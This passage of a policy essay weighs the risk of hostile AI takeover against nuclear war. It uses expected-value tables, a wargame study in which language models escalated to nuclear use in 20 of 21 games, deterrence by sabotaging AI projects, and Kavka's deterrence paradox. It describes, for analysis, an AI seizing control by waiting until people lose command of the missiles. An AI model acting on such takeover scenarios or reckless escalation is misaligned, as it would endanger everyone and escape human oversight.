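Suppose that humanity can build a superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of hostile machine rule, or wait thirty years with a 14% chance of nuclear war. Let *A* be how bad hostile machine rule would be, compared with a free and peaceful future, and *W* how bad the war would be. Waiting is better when

0.10*A* > 0.14*W*,

which means when hostile machine rule is more than 1.4 times as bad as the war.

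With the invented values used earlier for a cruel ruler (−1) and a nuclear catastrophe (0.3), *A* is 2 and *W* is 0.7, so machine rule is almost three times as bad as nuclear catastrophe and waiting is clearly better. If the ruler is kind (0.8), machine rule is less than a third as bad as nuclear catastrophe, and waiting is a mistake.

The dispute over soot could decide the matter for someone who counts only deaths and expects hostile machines to kill everyone. If the war would kill 5 billion people, extinction is about 1.7 times as bad as the war, only a little above the break-even point. If the war would kill 360 million, extinction is about 23 times as bad.

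The break-even of 1.4 rests on the generous assumptions that thirty years of waiting would remove all the AI risk and that AI would end all the nuclear risk. Research during the wait might remove only part of the AI risk. AI might end the nuclear risk if it had decisive control over every arsenal, but not if it only advised governments. If waiting removes a share *u* of the AI risk, and AI would have removed a share *v* of the nuclear risk, the break-even becomes 1.4*v*/*u*.

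| Waiting removes | AI would end all the nuclear risk | AI would end half of it | AI would end a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI risk | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Half of it | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| A quarter of it | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.56 |

If waiting removed none of the AI risk, people would face thirty years of nuclear danger for nothing. If AI did nothing about nuclear weapons, any reduction in AI risk would justify waiting, and the case would be stronger still if AI made nuclear war more likely. (The calculation also leaves out people whom a kind AI might have saved from ordinary death, the main consideration in Bostrom's 2026 timing model.)

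The annual risk of nuclear war affects the result as much as either assumption does. At the experts' estimate of 0.25% a year, the thirty-year risk is about 7%, and the break-even falls from 1.4 to about 0.7. At the superforecasters' 0.05%, the break-even is about 0.15, so waiting would be better even if machine rule were only a sixth as bad as the war. These estimates are for wars that kill 10 million people or more, so they probably overstate the risk of the much larger wars compared here.

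Whether waiting is better depends partly on how good life under machines would be. Suppose Greenblatt's guess of 10% is the chance of any kind of takeover, that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, and that the rest leave people with a future worth *m* on average. If the nuclear risk is 14%, waiting is better only when *m* is below about 0.03, so life under the machines would have to be hardly better than extinction. If the risk is 7%, waiting is better whenever *m* is below about 0.66. Two people with the same opinion of machine rule could therefore choose differently because one trusts Wagner's rate and the other trusts the experts'.

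Thirty years is also arbitrary, and people could stop waiting sooner. Each extra year adds roughly *r* to the risk of war, so waiting is worthwhile only while research reduces the AI risk enough to make up for that. Suppose hostile machine rule and the war are equally bad, the AI risk starts at 10%, and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. If the annual war risk is 0.5%, people should wait about seven years, until the AI risk has fallen to 5%. If it is 0.25%, they should wait about thirteen. If machine rule is almost three times as bad as the war, they should wait about seventeen years even with an annual war risk of 0.5%.

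Governments could also make waiting safer. Williams and colleagues asked experts about six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews to prevent accidental or mistaken launches. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe, which would reduce Wagner's 14% to about 7%. But the experts gave the crisis network only a 15% chance of adoption, and the reviews no higher a chance.

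## Whether avoiding machine rule and avoiding nuclear war are really alternatives

Calculations about how long to wait assume that keeping control means accepting some risk of nuclear war. Many people who worry about both dangers disagree. They think a race to build powerful AI could itself start a nuclear war, in which case slowing the race would reduce both risks. If a race only doubled the yearly risk that experts estimate, the chance of nuclear war over ten years would be about 5% instead of 2.5%.

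### How a race could lead to war

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another largely because each could hit back, and AI might take that ability away. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could help one state find its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down their missiles. That state could then attack or coerce its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation. The rivals' leaders might prefer to attack before they lost the ability to retaliate. They would have to decide before they knew whether the other state's AI project would succeed, so even a project that was going to fail could provoke a war.

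Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Bertrand Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Historians dispute how far he went, but while only America had the bomb, he did favour threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He told the BBC in 1959 that he had expected the Russians to give way, though he admitted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. His position is more consistent with his argument against Hook than it seems, because a war in 1947 would not have threatened everyone on Earth.

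Cold War attitudes could also make machine rule more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who think "Better dead than Red" would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large. People who say they would fight rather than submit to machines could therefore, out of the same defiance, help put machines in charge if their first fear is submitting to other people.

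### AI in a nuclear crisis

A war could also start because leaders took an AI system's advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how such systems reason about nuclear weapons by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash take the roles of opposing national leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

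The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved. Any nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew this was an accident.

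At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns. Most of this use involved tactical weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidental escalation, once from a final warning and once from a more limited nuclear campaign. No model made even a small concession, and opponents backed down from nuclear threats and attacks only 25% of the time. In one game Gemini threatened the other side's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together", a position close to "better dead than red".

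The obvious criticism is that the game's rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively in a turn gained territory, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so conceding could lose a player the game. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had deadlines, and some scenarios included a warning to a player that its opportunity might not come again.

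Payne replies to a related complaint, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He points out that each model played both countries, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same briefings. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost every one of those games against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight.

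This answers the complaint about the Cold War better than the complaint about the rules. GPT-5.2 lost when it showed restraint, as any cautious player would in a game that rewards the more aggressive side. No humans played, so nobody knows whether people would have done better under the same rules. The sample was also small, and all three companies have since released newer models. The games are therefore poor evidence that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but they are better evidence that a model that is cautious in one setting can be reckless in another, especially under a deadline. A government that expected a rival to complete a decisive AI system within months would face that kind of deadline.

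Payne acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Common Dreams, says military planners with very little time might have stronger incentives to rely on them.

AI could contribute to a war without recommending one. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin argue that current systems could do so by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading decision-makers with information during a crisis. Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied one of these blind spots, psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Someone who feels little difference between one million deaths and a hundred million will struggle to weigh a nuclear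 war against any other outcome. This matters a great deal in the United States, because the president alone can order a launch.

Governments have taken a first step towards keeping machines out of the decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes that agreement as only a starting point. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still act on false information. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Erin Dumbacher worries that a faked video or a mistaken AI analysis could persuade a leader that an attack was coming, according to a Bulgarian summary of her *Foreign Affairs* article, Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*

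AI might also prevent such mistakes. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that using AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. A system that recognised false alarms more reliably than a tired officer would make war less likely. Nobody has shown which effect would be larger, so the claim that AI raises nuclear risk is plausible but unproven. The claim that a race raises it is easier to defend, because frightened governments could start a war even if the software worked.

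### Deterrence by sabotage

If an AI race is so dangerous, governments might want to stop it by force, but that could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give its owner control over everyone else. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. This deterrence does not require a treaty, unlike the ban Yudkowsky wanted in 2023. Each state only has to recognise that its rivals would sabotage such a project in self-defence, whether they feared it would succeed or feared its makers would lose control of it.

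The threatened measures form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers quietly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would probably not need missiles, because milder methods would work. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that AI inspectors could check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

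Sabotage has precedents. Barnett and Scher mention the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against Iran's and North Korea's. None of these started a nuclear war, but of the three targets only North Korea had nuclear weapons, and the sabotage did not stop it from getting them. A sabotage campaign against China or the United States would be far more dangerous.

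The threat could also become less stable as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run may look like ordinary commercial work. A state that attacked too readily would start needless conflicts, but one that waited for certainty might act too late. Secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring anyone if the victim blames a faulty chip.

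### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Suppose that sabotage fails and the only way left to stop a rival is nuclear war. A government might sincerely threaten that war and still believe it would be wrong to fight it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this problem during the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a country in the following position:

- To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people in return.
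- That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harm it threatens is no greater, or not much greater, than the harm it would prevent.
- If the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Most people think it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. A man who plans to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not innocent, even if the insult never comes. Kavka thought deterrence was an exception, because a country intends to retaliate so that it never has to. He argued that when enough lives are at stake and the risk of having to retaliate is small, it can be right to form the intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out.

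With some invented numbers, a threat against an AI project works in the same way. Suppose that a rival's project has a 50% chance of ending in machine rule, and that a nuclear war to stop it would be twice as bad as machine rule. If machine rule has a cost of *A*, letting the project go ahead costs 0.5*A* on average, while fighting costs 2*A*. Fighting is four times as bad. But suppose that a sincere threat to fight would make the rival give up nine times out of ten. The threat then costs

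0.1 × 2*A* = 0.2*A*,

which is less than half the cost of letting the project go ahead. On these figures, a government that thinks war is much worse than machine rule should still threaten war, as long as the threat fails less than a quarter of the time.

The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but stressed that not every threat is paradoxical. A conventional strike on a data centre could still prevent the harm, whereas nuclear retaliation comes too late to save the people it avenges. With the same numbers, and assuming the strike would stop the project, carrying it out would be right if the chance of setting off a nuclear war were below 25%. The paradox is clearest for a threat to retaliate after machines have taken over, because by then nuclear weapons might kill billions without restoring anyone's freedom.

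People could also threaten the machines with nuclear attack. An AI system that depended on power stations and factories might not try to take control if it expected humans to destroy them in response. But a capable system could wait until people no longer controlled the missiles, and the threat would do little to prevent a gradual loss of control.

Kavka's argument has critics. Yudkowsky, who wrote that threatening force is morally not very different from using it, would presumably reject his distinction. David Gauthier argued that a person with good reason to form a deterrent intention may also have good reason to carry it out. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, agrees with Kavka that an immoral intention is not what is wrong with nuclear deterrence, but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against it. In the AI case, one such argument is that if the threat has a 10% chance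 of failing, the people who die in the resulting war do not benefit from the 90% chance that it would have worked.

Kavka also argued that rational and morally good leaders could not sincerely intend to do what they knew would be wrong, even if having the intention would save the world. They would first have to become worse people, or else hand the decision to someone who wanted revenge or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

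Automation might make threats more convincing. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that AI could make automation useful for nuclear blackmail as well as for deterrence. They gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons if it intervenes. Some read that humans would carry out the threat, and others that an automated system would. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, citizens who read about the automated system were about 13% more likely to think Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people did not change their minds, but the experiment suggests that a government could gain from giving up control of its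 weapons, as the President does at the start of *Colossus*. A government that did this to make a threat against machine rule believable would be letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

A government's claim to prefer war is therefore weak evidence that it does. A government that dreads war can have good reason to say it would fight, and one that would fight may keep quiet to avoid provoking an attack. Polls have the same problem to a lesser extent. A Soviet official who read in 1961 that 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism had a reason to be careful, so even an American who wanted peace had a reason to say they preferred war. Probably few respondents were thinking so strategically. Still, if researchers ever ask about machine rule, they should ask people privately what they would want their leaders to do after a threat had failed.

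### Other ways out

Many people want governments to avoid having to make such threats. They would start by slowing the race, since it could cause both catastrophes. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and urged world leaders to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms race. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports the assembly's warning that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, the only one of the three steps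 that a company could take alone.

A negotiated pause or ban would go much further. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary one would hold, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but a weaker one against a treaty with inspections, which they themselves hope their standoff will encourage. Rivals have also kept agreements that left them vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that neither could strike first and expect to survive the reply. The United States withdrew after thirty years, about as long as Yudkowsky guessed it might take to learn how to make superhuman AI safe.

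The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict the kind of AI that people build. In a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence with autonomy and generality. A program that predicts protein shapes can be far better at that task than any scientist and still be unable to run a government. Aguirre called for limits on the computing power developers may use, and for strict legal liability for those who build systems with all three qualities.

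This proposal would reduce one of the main drawbacks of delay, because narrower systems might still help cure diseases while researchers worked on the problem of control. A system that acts only when a person asks it to is also unlikely to become a ruler. But a programmer can easily make a general question-answering model autonomous by writing a fairly simple program that keeps prompting it to continue with a task. Companies and armies would have strong reasons to do this, since a system that needs constant supervision saves less work and reacts more slowly.

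Governments could also deal with the nuclear weapons themselves. Slovic thinks nuclear war may be inevitable unless people eliminate the weapons, and Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* presents lowering the risk now and abolishing the weapons later as steps on the same path. Abolition would also remove the kind of arsenal that Colossus used to enforce its rule. But an AI race makes abolition harder, because a state that feared a rival's AI would be especially reluctant to give up its nuclear weapons.

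### If the other ways fail

Those who expect these efforts to fail think they only postpone the hard choice. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have more trouble finding those chips. Eventually some government or company will break the agreement. If sabotage does not stop the project, other governments will have to attack a nuclear-armed country or let it finish. They might have only weeks to decide, with poor information about how dangerous the project is.

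How often governments would have to choose between war and machine rule depends on how well the earlier measures work. Suppose an agreement has an even chance of holding, and sabotage has an even chance of stopping anyone who breaks it. Governments would then face the choice in one case out of four. If each measure had only a 10% chance of working, they would face it in about four cases out of five. People who think governments would have to make this choice and people who don't may therefore agree about which outcome is worse, and disagree mainly about how likely agreements and sabotage are to work.

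Treating the choice as inevitable can also help bring it about. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that comparing AI too closely with nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. A government that expected every agreement to fail would have little reason to negotiate one. It might instead bury its data centres and aim missiles at its rival's, and the rival would probably do the same.

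But governments can't avoid thinking about the last step. If a rival knew a country would accept machine rule rather than risk nuclear war, the rival could answer a cyberattack on its data centres with something worse and expect the country to back down. If the rival knew the country would fight, it might stop building or attack first.
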